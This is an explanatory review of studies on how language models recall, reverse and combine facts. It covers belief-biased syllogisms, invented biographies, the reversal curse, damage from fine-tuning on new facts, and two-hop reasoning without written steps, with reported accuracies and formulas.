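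Unfamiliar spelling could also hurt models through tokenisation, as the random labels did. To test this, Khouja and colleagues made a multilingual model, Aya-23-35B, process the words one character at a time or with dashes between the characters:

| Text given to the model | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Usual tokens | 0.087 | 0.050 |
| Dashes between characters | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| Single characters | 0.053 | 0.035 |

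They conclude that tokenisation alone doesn't explain the drop, because separating the characters didn't help with problems disguised by changed spelling. But separating the characters of the original problems, which breaks up familiar tokens, lowered the score from 0.087 to 0.051, almost exactly the score on the disguised versions. Perhaps the model needs familiar tokens to recognise a language it knows, in which case it is hard to tell whether the drop comes from tokenisation or from failing to recognise the language. The scores are also very low, and more of the answers were unreadable when the characters were separated.

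The link with the number of speakers is better evidence that stored knowledge matters. If strange spelling alone lowered scores, it should lower them about as much for a problem in an obscure language as for one in Japanese. Khouja and colleagues have shown that knowledge inflates some of the original scores, but scores on the disguised problems may still underestimate how well a model reasons.

### Belief and logic in people

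The content of a problem can affect reasoning even when every word is familiar. Psychologists call this a content effect. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, give this example:

1. All students read.
2. Some people who read also write essays.
3. Therefore some students write essays.

The argument is invalid, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. Many people accept it anyway. They are much less likely to accept it when "are professors" replaces "write essays", since they doubt that any students are professors. Psychologists call this belief bias. In a 1983 study by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but less often.

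Framing can reduce the conflict between belief and logic. Dias and Harris (1988) gave young children premises that contradicted what they knew, for example that all cats bark. The children reasoned better when the experimenter presented the premises as make-believe. A child who answers that Rex the cat doesn't bark may therefore be able to make the inference but unwilling to accept the premise. Testers of language models face the same ambiguity when they put false statements in a prompt, and they can check for it by adding that the statements describe an imaginary world.

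### Content effects in language models

Lampinen and colleagues gave people and several language models the same problems with believable, unbelievable and nonsense content. Content had little effect on easy problems, and both groups could usually work out what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. On arguments like the one about students, people and all the models did better when belief supported the correct answer. Most of the models' bias, like people's, came from accepting believable conclusions whether or not they followed.

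Nonsense words removed the influence of belief, but they didn't make the test neutral. People and models were slightly inclined to call nonsense arguments valid, and two of the older models, GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla, strongly tended to do so whether or not the arguments were valid. A test would therefore have overestimated these two models' reasoning if it used only valid nonsense arguments and underestimated it if it used only invalid ones.

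Nonsense words sometimes even improved models' performance. Lampinen and colleagues also used the Wason selection task, in which a person sees cards showing D, F, 3 and 7 and chooses which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on the other side. The correct choice is D and 7. People and models generally found the task easier when the rule was realistic, such as one about drinking age. But some models did better when the rule used nonsense nouns than when it linked familiar nouns arbitrarily.

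The effect persists in some newer models. SemEval, a series of shared challenges in language processing, devoted a task to it in 2026. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the dataset has 960 arguments divided equally between valid and invalid, believable and unbelievable. The combined score penalises a system for any content effect, CE, measured in percentage points:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{Accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + CE)}$$

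Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arguments with abstract placeholders in place of real things. It reached 96.34% accuracy with a content effect of only 2.15 points, yet its combined score was 44.86. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) found a high content effect in the small model Qwen 3 4B, and it objects that the formula for the combined score can penalize accurate systems too heavily. The objection is sound because, with 240 arguments in each group, an unbiased system that is right 96% of the time would often show differences of a point or two by chance, and a one-point effect would reduce its score from 96 to 57.

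Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, use a simpler measure. If A is a model's accuracy on each group of arguments, v and i stand for valid and invalid, and plus and minus for conclusions that are true and false in the real world, then

$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{v+} - A_{v-}) + (A_{i-} - A_{i+})\right]$$

When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer immediately, it correctly judged 100% of valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61% of those with false ones. For invalid arguments, it was right 98% of the time when the conclusion was false and 67.5% when it was true. Its content effect, the average of these two gaps, was 0.348. With chain of thought, the effect fell to 0.096, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 0.213 to 0.014.

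Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They took a model's average internal activity when it judged arguments valid and when it judged them invalid, and subtracted one from the other. They did the same for statements it judged true and false. The two differences pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction), while unrelated judgements, such as whether a request was harmful, gave values near zero. Adding the "true" direction to the model's activity could make it call an invalid argument valid. This is good evidence that belief influences the judgement of validity, because changing the activity linked to belief changed that judgement.

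Writing out the reasoning removed most of the bias in these models, so the choice of content matters most when an experimenter makes a model answer without reasoning first. In such a test, an invented fact about Mira Quist works better than a false statement about cats, because it contradicts nothing the model learned in training.

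## Invented facts learned in training

Experimenters study recall failures by putting invented facts into a model's weights. They can train a new model only on invented text, so that no other knowledge interferes, or they can fine-tune an existing model, whose weights already encode English and a good deal about the world.

### 100,000 biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained new models on invented biographies. A program made up 100,000 people with unique names and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, all drawn independently at random. The employer determined the sixth attribute, the city where the person worked. The program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 patterns. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied Communications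 at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. The biographies always gave the facts in the same order and used the person's name only in the first sentence.

The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model of 124 million parameters on all 100,000 biographies.
2. Fine-tune it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"
3. Ask the same six questions about the other half.

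The model has been trained on the biographies of the people in step 3 but not on questions about them. The question training in step 2 is necessary because a model trained only on biographies has not learned to answer questions. If that training included questions about everyone, though, the model could learn the answers from it instead of from the biographies.

After 540 passes through the biographies, the model predicted the first token of each attribute in them with over 99% accuracy, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the held-out people correctly. Even that figure overstates how much it could recall. The model got 33% of the birth dates right, which accounts for 5.5 of the 9.7 points. It could also get about one in seven cities of work right by always guessing New York, where many of the employers are.

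Allen-Zhu and Li then changed only the biographies:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about held-out people |
|---|---|
| One version | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, facts always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, facts in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Shuffling the facts once, so that each person still had a single biography, lowered the score to 4.4%. Training on several arrangements of the same person's facts helped. Without this variety, even a model with 682 million parameters still failed after 1,350 passes through the single biographies.

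### Why this is failed recall

The model can complete the facts in their original sentences, so by the definitions used here it has encoded them. Each question asks for one fact that a biography states outright, so faulty inference does not explain the failure. The questions are also not too hard to learn, because the same question training worked well on models trained on varied biographies.

A more serious alternative is that step 2 overwrote what the model learned in step 1. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by freezing the original weights and training only a small set of additional ones, a method called LoRA. Accuracy improved only slightly, so this kind of forgetting can't be the main cause.

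The researchers also used a simple classifier to try to read each person's attributes from the model's internal activity at several points in the biography. In the model trained on one version of each biography, the classifier could identify the employer only 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, when its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled versions, it could identify nearly every attribute before the biography had stated any of them.

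So the first model had tied the employer to all the text before it, roughly as "the person born on October 2, 1996 who studied Communications at MIT works for Meta". A question that gives only the name doesn't supply enough of that text. The model did better on birth dates because only the name comes before them.

A tester who used only the original sentences would conclude that this model knows nearly all 300,000 facts about the held-out people, while one who used only questions would put the number below 30,000. Both would be right about what they measured. The gap was more than a matter of wording the questions better, because most of the facts stayed inaccessible after every kind of question training that Allen-Zhu and Li tried.

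When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each member of a "celebrity" group several varied biographies, the model also got better at answering questions about people who still had only one. It seems to have learned to attach facts to names in general.

### How recall develops

Zucchet and colleagues followed this habit as it formed. They compared their small model with an imaginary reader who knows how common each birthplace or employer is but knows nothing about any individual. If p(v) is the share of people with the value v, the lowest average prediction loss this reader can achieve is the entropy:

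$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

If a model's loss on held-back sentence patterns is lower than H, the model must know something about particular people. The model's loss fell to H quickly and stayed there for a long time before the model began to learn about particular people. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

During the plateau, the model's attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, came to focus on the person's name when the model had to predict an attribute. To test whether the lack of this focus had held learning back, the researchers copied attention patterns from a trained model into a new one. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. This is good evidence that the model develops a way to look up a person before it learns most of the facts. It also suggests that a tester who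 stops training too early may mistake a slow start for an inability to learn.

As the model began to learn about the people in its training data, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people it had never encountered. So a specific, confident answer about an invented person is weak evidence that the model has learned about that person. Asking about people left out of training shows how often such answers are right by luck.

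The order of training matters too. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people with the biographies from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. They compare this to studying for the test, because the model first learned facts from the questions and answers and only later connected them with the biographies.

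Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, fine-tuned three existing models of 2.8 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 10,000 invented people and on questions about half of them. They either mixed the biographies and questions together or trained in two stages. The models stored the biographies successfully both ways, but they scored over 38 points higher on questions about the other half after mixed training.

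They then measured failed recall inside the network. They trained a simple readout to identify an attribute from the model's internal state when it answers a question, then applied the same readout to its state when it completes the biography. If the readout is right for a share A_bio of the facts in the biographies and A_q in the questions, then

$$\text{failure ratio}=\frac{A_{\text{bio}}-A_{\text{q}}}{A_{\text{bio}}}$$

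For example, with 90% in the biographies and 30% in the questions, two-thirds of the stored facts would not be retrieved. In the Llama model, the ratio was high for every attribute after two-stage training and low after mixed training. The model's internal states were consistent with this. For a person's job, the state produced by the question closely matched the state produced by the biography in 76% of cases after mixed training, but in only 20% after two-stage training.

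Zhang and colleagues call this causal evidence that mismatched states prevent recall. It shows where the facts get lost, but proving the cause would require changing the states and checking whether the answers improve. Their biographies also kept the facts in a fixed order, and two-stage training does worst under that condition. Allen-Zhu and Li's two-stage training reached 96.6% with five reworded and shuffled versions of each biography, so separate stages don't by themselves prevent recall.

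### Reciting a text and learning its facts

Biographies built from sentence patterns are easy to control but don't read much like ordinary text. The documents in FictionalQA (Kirchenbauer et al., ICLR 2026) are closer to ordinary text. To detect verbatim memorisation, Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave a model the beginning of a document and checked whether it reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly. Models almost never did this for documents they had not trained on.

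For the first few hundred training steps, the models got better at predicting both the training documents and other documents about the same events. With further repetition, they came closer to reciting the training documents perfectly but got worse at predicting the others. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues made invented documents half or all of the training text instead of 5%, the models memorised them with no period of generalising. Perfect recitation is therefore a poor sign that a model is ready for questions, and may mean that the experimenter has trained it for too long.

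The dataset separates facts from style less well. Models also got better at predicting documents about events they had never encountered, and their best scores on these were only slightly worse than on new documents about familiar events. As with the earlier multiple-choice questions, much of the improvement may come from learning what this kind of document usually contains.

Models can sometimes learn a fact better from text that implies it than from text that states it directly. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) taught models invented facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion. One set of training texts stated each fact plainly in ten wordings. The other implied it through a small puzzle, for example by giving three cities different colours and then saying that the capital of Andoria is green.

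Llama 3 8B answered every direct question correctly after either kind of training. But after the plain statements, it got only 58.2% of multiple-choice questions and 52.5% of reversed questions right, compared with 98.8% and 97.5% after the puzzles. After the plain statements, it also gave "Copperton" almost the same probability following "the capital city of Andoria is" as following "the capital city of Andoria is not", so it had apparently learned to associate the two names without learning how they are related.

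The result for reversed questions may partly reflect the order of facts in the training text. In the published example puzzle, the city comes before the country, which is the order a reversed question needs. That order can't explain the improvement on multiple choice, where the direction of the question stayed the same.

### Simple operations on stored facts

A model may recall a fact perfectly and still have trouble using it. In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li started with a model that had been trained on five shuffled biographies of each person and could state nearly everyone's birth date and major. They then trained it to answer questions that require one small operation on these facts, such as whether Anya was born in an even month. They also gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score and asked whose major was luckier.

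Half of the training examples wrote out the relevant fact before the answer, and half answered at once. The table shows how the same model did on new people in each style after training on 50,000 others:

| Question | Guessing | Immediate answer | Fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Was this person born in a later month than that one? | 54.2% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
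| Is this person's major luckier than that one's? | 50.5% | 55.0% | 99.6% |
| How much luckier is it? | 1.0% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

The model had clearly learned the luckiness scores, because it used them almost perfectly once it had written down the two majors. It had also learned the majors, but it could not recall and compare two of them without writing them down. Even on the easy task of sorting months into even and odd, a model trained only on immediate answers needed examples from 10,000 people to reach 76% accuracy, though there are only twelve months to learn.

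As in the Einstein and Witten test, these errors look like faulty inference but may be failed recall, because the model may never retrieve the majors internally when it answers the question about luck.

Another of Allen-Zhu and Li's tests makes this more plausible. They found that a model could give a full date such as "October 2, 1996" and still struggle when asked only for the year, which requires no calculation. The model had learned to produce the year after the month and day, and could not easily give it without them.

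Allen-Zhu and Li found similar weaknesses in the 2023 version of GPT-4. It could state celebrities' birth dates 99% of the time, but when it had to answer immediately which of two people born between 1900 and 1910 was older, it was right only 52.3% of the time. They suggest that larger models may not easily overcome this weakness. In Greenblatt's test, however, Claude Opus 4.5 successfully added recalled numbers without writing anything down, which is evidence against their suggestion.

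### The reversal curse

The models failed most completely on reverse questions. The biographies give the name first, so Allen-Zhu and Li described a person and asked for the name. Accuracy was near zero even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for the first name. Neither varied biographies nor mixed training helped. Accuracy improved only when the training text put some of the attributes before the name.

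Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, independently found the same thing in existing models. They used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of *A Journey Through Time*, and Uriah Hawthorne, composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund and colleagues paired the names and descriptions at random, so a name gives no clue to the description.

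For 30 celebrities, the training sentences always put the name before the description, and for another 30 they put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third group appeared in both orders, to give the models a chance to learn that such sentences are reversible. Berglund and colleagues then questioned the models in wordings they had not seen. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows:

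| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly an effect of scoring, since a description is harder to match exactly than a name. Bigger models and more data made no difference. Given a description, the models assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

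The pattern also appears with real people, though less starkly. GPT-4 correctly named the parent in 79% of the celebrity-parent pairs Berglund and colleagues tested, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they took the pairs it got right and asked for the parent's famous child, it answered correctly only 33% of the time. They note that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal personal information, but models without such training showed the same imbalance.

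### Failed deduction or failed recall

An early abstract of *The Reversal Curse* describes the result as "a basic failure of logical deduction". The argument is that if Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, then the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne, so anyone who has learned one should accept the other. Berglund and colleagues dropped the phrase from a later abstract. In the paper, they call the comparison with deduction a simplification, because a model trained to predict what people write might have made the inference without showing it in its answers.

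The failure is one of deduction only if the model has the premise available when it answers. The question "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" doesn't mention Hawthorne. If the model can recall the fact only when given his name, it has no premise to reverse, and it fails before any deduction could start.

The likely cause, as sketched by Berglund and colleagues, is how training works. Training on "A is B" adjusts the network to get from A to B but never requires it to get from B to A, so it may not learn to do so. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this account. On one reversal task, a model from the GLM family, which has a different training objective, scored about 80%, while Llama scored 0%. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) also treats left-to-right training as a possible cause and proposes a change to the training, though neither this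 change nor the different objective teaches the model logic.

On the definitions used here, this error is a recall failure, because "A is B" and "B is A" count as one fact, which the model has encoded. WikiProfile's finding that models can often recognise the answers to reversed questions they can't answer unaided supports this classification, at least for real facts. But there is a good objection to it. A fact that is merely hard to reach should leave some trace, such as a slight preference for the right name, and Berglund and colleagues found none. In 11 of their 12 training runs, the right name was a little less likely than the random one, although no single difference was statistically significant. It may be more accurate to say that the model stored the link in one direction and lacks the other, which would be missing knowledge if the two directions counted as separate facts.

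A further test could let the model write out each celebrity's description before choosing, so that it would only need to recall facts in the direction it learned them. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's examples, GPT-4 did something similar to find the Bible verse before a given one. It wrote down the given verse's number, subtracted one, and recited the verse with that number.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

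If models fail because they cannot retrieve a fact, they should succeed when the fact is in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this with the invented celebrities. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the whole dataset or put the whole dataset in its prompt. They then gave the model a description and compared the probability it assigned to the right name with those it assigned to three others. On reversed questions, the model was almost always right when the dataset was in the prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning.

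The model can therefore reverse such statements, so it is hard to argue that it generally fails at deduction. The comparison also shows that a score near zero needs careful interpretation. Random guessing among four names would be right 25% of the time, and the model scored about that before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it scored lower because it always preferred names that had appeared at the end of training sentences, whatever the description. This bias might also explain why random names scored slightly better than the correct ones in Berglund and colleagues' runs.

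The prompt's advantage was smaller with nonsense statements, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the strange words may interfere with reasoning over a long prompt.

The reversal curse was smaller again with a richer body of facts. The researchers replaced the names of 110 real categories of animals and objects with invented words, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes", and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. After fine-tuning on these articles, the model did better than chance on reversed statements, probably because other facts gave it a second route to the answer. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may struggle to reverse it, but "eagles have wings" also suggests that eagles are birds. The reversal curse is therefore worst with isolated facts, and experimenters often present invented facts in isolation.

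In the hardest test, the training articles gave only the larger category a thing belonged to, and the model had to infer its other properties. Putting the articles in the prompt hardly helped, which suggests that the model's difficulty wasn't only in recalling facts from its weights. But the prompt contained only a random eighth of the articles, because the model performed poorly with more, so some of the necessary facts may have been missing or hard to find.

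Lampinen and colleagues closed most of the gap by having a language model write rewordings, reversals and other inferences from the training text, then adding these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model often did better than the one with the facts in its prompt. The added text helps a model learn new facts, but it would invalidate a diagnostic test. Once the training text contains "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", a correct answer no longer shows that the model reversed anything.

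### Damage to older facts

Teaching a model invented facts can make it state falsehoods about things it already knew. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, from November 2025, reports a controlled test of this. The researchers first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the birth year, death year, major and university of invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about these attributes. In some runs, all the questions about one attribute, such as majors, were about people the model had never encountered.

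Learning the new people's majors more than halved the model's accuracy on the majors of people it already knew. Accuracy also fell, but less, on questions about the other attributes and about real entities. Even a few new facts greatly reduced accuracy if the training contained no familiar facts of the same type. When the researchers put new facts into a reasoning exercise instead, accuracy fell on both that exercise and plain questions.

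They link the errors to attention. After learning new facts, the model attended less to the person's name in a question and relied more on the surrounding words. The damage spread most easily to questions with similar wording. In Zucchet and colleagues' small models, by contrast, attention stayed stable while the stored associations deteriorated. The two studies used different models and training, so both may be right. The distinction matters to a tester because a model that attends too little to a name may still store the fact, while one whose associations have deteriorated may not.

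Either kind of damage can look like faulty reasoning. Suppose a model knows each of the two facts behind a question 90% of the time, independently, so it knows both facts for 81 questions out of 100. Further training then lowers its knowledge of each fact to 45%, so it knows both for only about 20. Even with perfect reasoning, it would now answer only those 20 correctly, apart from lucky guesses. A tester who had checked the model's knowledge of the facts before the further training would count 61 failures among the 81 questions and report a compositionality gap of 75%.

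Testing the single facts after all training is over, on the same weights used for the combined questions, avoids this mistake. Adding a small number of familiar facts near the end of training also reduced the damage substantially. A comparison model trained the same way on familiar facts alone would show how much damage remained.

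## Combining invented facts stored in the weights

A model that has learned that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing may still be unable to say where Russ's spouse was born. If it can state both facts when asked, a gap in its training cannot explain the error. Since 2024, several groups have taught models invented facts and then asked them questions like this. The results depend heavily on where the model encountered the facts and on whether it can write out its steps.

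### The two-hop curse

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, invented 693 chains like this one, each consisting of a person, a spouse and the spouse's birth city. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on both facts in every chain. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the combined question, answered once with written steps and once without. This gave the models examples of combining facts and an incentive to learn a general method for it. The combined questions about the other 243 chains were the test. Counting every wording, the training data came to

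$$450\times 4\times 30 + 243\times 2\times 30 = 68{,}580$$

pairs of questions and answers.

After this training, the models answered single-fact questions almost perfectly. They also did well on the new combined questions when they could write out their steps, but all four scored at chance when they had to answer immediately.

Accuracy alone could miss a slight preference for the right city. Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured prediction loss, which falls as a model gives the correct answer more probability. If $c_i$ is the correct city for question $q_i$, and σ shuffles the answers among the questions, they compared

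$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log p(c_i\mid q_i)\quad\text{with}\quad -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log p(c_{\sigma(i)}\mid q_i)$$

A model that always gave the correct city twice the probability of the shuffled one would have a loss difference of log 2, about 0.69. In Llama and Qwen, the two losses were nearly identical throughout training, so the correct city wasn't even a frequent second choice.

The direct check on the single facts was weak because it reused questions from the training data, so a model could pass it by reciting. The answers with written steps are better evidence that the models had usable facts, because the models had to state both facts in response to a question they had never seen, and mostly did. GPT-4o did worse at this than GPT-4o-mini, possibly because OpenAI's fine-tuning service teaches it new facts less well. When Balesni and colleagues removed the worked examples from the training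 data, Llama got much worse at answering with written steps, but its immediate answers stayed at chance with every mixture of training data they tried.

Two attempts to change what happened inside the network also failed. In one, the researchers forced the network to store the facts across its layers in the order the question needs them. In the other, they rewarded it during training for representing the spouse internally while it processed the question. The second failure is hard to interpret because the network learned to represent the spouse only for the couples in its training questions. It still didn't find Hay on new questions, so the experiment could not test whether finding Hay would have been enough.

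### Two facts in one document

Llama answered some new combined questions immediately when Balesni and colleagues repeated the training with both facts about a couple in the same document, always in the order that the question needs. Putting a few sentences about Russ's height and love of bouldering between the two facts made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered the accuracy, and facts about ten lowered it to chance, although the loss stayed lower than for random answers.

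This is weaker evidence of combining facts than it seems because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, the model may have linked Russ directly with Showing. The three other couples don't remove this problem, because a model that linked Russ with all four cities in his document and then guessed would be right a quarter of the time. The wrong answers could help, since a loose association with the document would poorly explain the model naming Russ's city far more often than the other three.

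Llama also answered some combined questions without fine-tuning when the prompt listed the facts about eleven couples in random order. It had not been trained on these names, so it could not have learned an association that way.

### An invented person and a real programming language

In a November 2025 revision, Balesni and colleagues tested chains that combined an invented fact with a real one. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on facts that linked invented people to real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked the model about real attributes of those things, such as who created Nadia's favourite language (Martin Odersky). They made 17 sets of about 20 invented facts and asked 63 kinds of question.

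The model answered over 99% of questions about the invented facts correctly and about 65% of those about the real ones. When it had to combine an invented fact with a real one without writing out any reasoning, it was right about 20% of the time, compared with nearly zero for two invented facts. If it knew both facts for about 65% of the questions and none of its correct answers were luck, it combined 20 out of every 65 pairs it knew, a compositionality gap of roughly 70%. The model can therefore combine an invented fact with a real one, but not reliably.

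No pretraining document could have linked Nadia with Odersky, which rules out a memorised answer. Names might help a little in some of the sets. In one example, Nadia was born in Finland, where Virtanen is a common surname. But nothing in her name points to Scala, and the average loss across all the sets was well below the loss for shuffled answers.

The result undermined the "curse" in the first title, a conjecture that language models completely fail to combine separately learned facts unless they write out the steps. Balesni and colleagues had compared it with the reversal curse as a possible fundamental limit. They had also suggested that it could benefit AI safety, since a model that can't reason silently would have to plan in text that people can read. Nadia's case contradicts the conjecture, because Llama learned about her and about Scala from separate documents, at different stages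 of training. Balesni and colleagues first added a notice to the 2024 version, warning that newer research contradicted it, and then gave the revision the neutral title *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. The revision still reports the failure with two invented facts, but as a result about one experimental setup.

They have no firm explanation for the difference between the two setups. In preliminary tests, it did not come from the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the use of several wordings. Fine-tuning can't fully explain it either, because the fact about Nadia also came from fine-tuning. One remaining difference is how much the model was trained on the bridge entity. Hay appeared in only two of the facts Llama was trained on, while Scala appears in many documents and in many different roles.

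### Friends and enemies

Testing whether such exposure matters requires controlling which people appear in text that combines facts. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues started from the format of Allen-Zhu and Li's 100,000 biographies and gave every person one friend and one enemy. They then split the people into an exposed half and a held-out half, keeping each person in the same half as their friend and enemy.

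The training text included five reworded and shuffled biographies of every person. For the exposed half only, it also included text that joined two facts, in one of two styles:

- **Bridge omitted:** "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford."
- **Bridge named:** "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford."

Some versions of the text expressed the same content as database entries instead of sentences. Karmim and colleagues trained small models of the GPT-2 type from scratch on this material and fine-tuned them on questions about three-quarters of the exposed people. They then tested them on the remaining exposed people and on the held-out half. The models always had to answer immediately. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

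| Text added for the exposed half | Exposed, single facts | Exposed, two hops | Held out, single facts | Held out, two hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 1 | 97 | 1 |
| Sentences, bridge omitted | 83 | 54 | 75 | 1 |
| Sentences, bridge named | 96 | 2 | 89 | 2 |
| Entries, bridge omitted | 96 | 71 | 40 | 1 |
| Entries, bridge named | 97 | 2 | 37 | 2 |
| All four kinds | 99 | 76 | 82 | 1 |

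Without the added text, the models recalled 97% of the single facts but could combine almost none of them. Larger models, with up to 774 million parameters (six times as many), did no better. These models learned all their facts in pretraining, so the failure that Balesni and colleagues found is not limited to fine-tuning.

The models' success with exposed people probably comes from recalling stored answers rather than combining facts. "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" states the answer to a two-hop question as a fact about Marcus. The test questions were new to the models in fine-tuning, but the pretraining text drew on the whole exposed half, apparently including the combined facts about the people tested. A model could learn such a sentence as it learns Marcus's own birthplace, without retrieving anything about Delia Crane. This would also explain why text that names the bridge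 didn't help by itself. A model that has just processed "Delia Crane was born in" can predict Ashford from the facts it has stored about Delia, without linking the city to Marcus.

Other results in the paper also suggest that the model had no general method for joining facts. Such a method should have brought some success on three-hop questions, but accuracy there stayed at 1% even for exposed people. A breakdown by type of fact shows that, with all four kinds of added text, the model could name an exposed person's friend or enemy only 60% of the time. It still answered 76% of the two-hop questions, which is unlikely if it had to identify the friend first. When Karmim and colleagues counted only the questions for which this model knew both single facts, its accuracy was 60%, compared with 76% overall, although knowing both facts should help a model that combines them.

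These comparisons need some caution because the paper's figures don't fully agree. No type of fact in the breakdown exceeds 95%, yet the reported average for the same people is 99%. The tables may come from different runs or use different scoring. Karmim and colleagues nevertheless conclude similarly that the added text teaches associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

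The held-out people are therefore the better test, and the models failed it in every setting. Some of these errors came from ignorance, because in most settings biographies made up only 30% of the training text, which reduced the models' knowledge of held-out people, in two cases to 40% or less. But the success rate was still zero when Karmim and colleagues counted only the questions for which the models knew both facts, so the compositionality gap was about 100%.

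Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA. When Karmim and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the model correctly answered 99% of two-hop questions about exposed people and 1% of those about held-out people. But it also recalled only 1% of the single facts about held-out people, so forgetting explains those two-hop errors.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can do this kind of reasoning without written steps only if its pretraining included text that combines facts. The result for Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is a partial counterexample, since no training text combined a fact about her with any other. But Scala, her bridge entity, had probably appeared in plenty of such text, and perhaps only the bridge entity needs to. The design can't test this because a held-out person's friend is always held out too. Giving some held-out people a friend who isn't held out would show whether it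 is enough for the bridge entity to appear in such text.

According to *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, transformers seem to need to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions immediately, but not if they write out the steps. If so, a model could have stored Delia's birthplace well enough to answer a question that names her, but lack the second copy it needs to answer immediately when the question identifies her only through Marcus.

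Karmim and colleagues' models are all tiny by current standards. They argue that size wouldn't change the result, because extra parameters can't supply missing training text. That is plausible for people who appear only in biographies, but it doesn't predict how large models will do on real facts, where exposure during training is hard to measure. For example, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*.

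### The same kind of chain from the prompt and from memory

Newer and much larger models also combine facts more easily when the facts are in front of them. In October 2026, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested open-weight models with their reasoning switched off. They sampled chains of one to six real facts from Wikidata. A two-hop example is the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. They dropped a chain if Wikidata directly linked two entities that weren't next to each other in it, since a model might then skip a step. This left 200 chains of each length, which they used in three ways:

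- **Prompt, invented names.** The prompt states the facts, but with an invented name for every entity.
- **Memory, real names.** The prompt contains only the question. The test uses a chain only if the model has correctly answered a separate question about each of its facts.
- **Prompt, real names.** The prompt states the facts with their real names, so the model can use both the text and its memory.

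When the facts were in the prompt, it also contained 16 decoy chains with the same relations.

At two hops, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered every question correctly when the prompt gave them the facts with invented names, but only 37% to 64% from memory. At four hops, none of them got more than 12% right from memory, while Kimi still got 81% right from the prompt. At six hops, scores from the prompt with invented names fell to between 4% and 29%, where picking the end of one of the 17 chains at random would score 6%.

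Unstable recall could explain some of the errors models made when answering from memory. But if a model recalled each fact 90% of the time and combined the facts perfectly, it would get 81% of two-hop questions and 66% of four-hop questions right. The actual scores were far lower, and they fell faster as hops were added than a constant failure rate would imply. A model that joins two facts correctly 64% of the time should manage the three joins in a four-hop question about 26% of the time, but no model scored above 12% on those questions.

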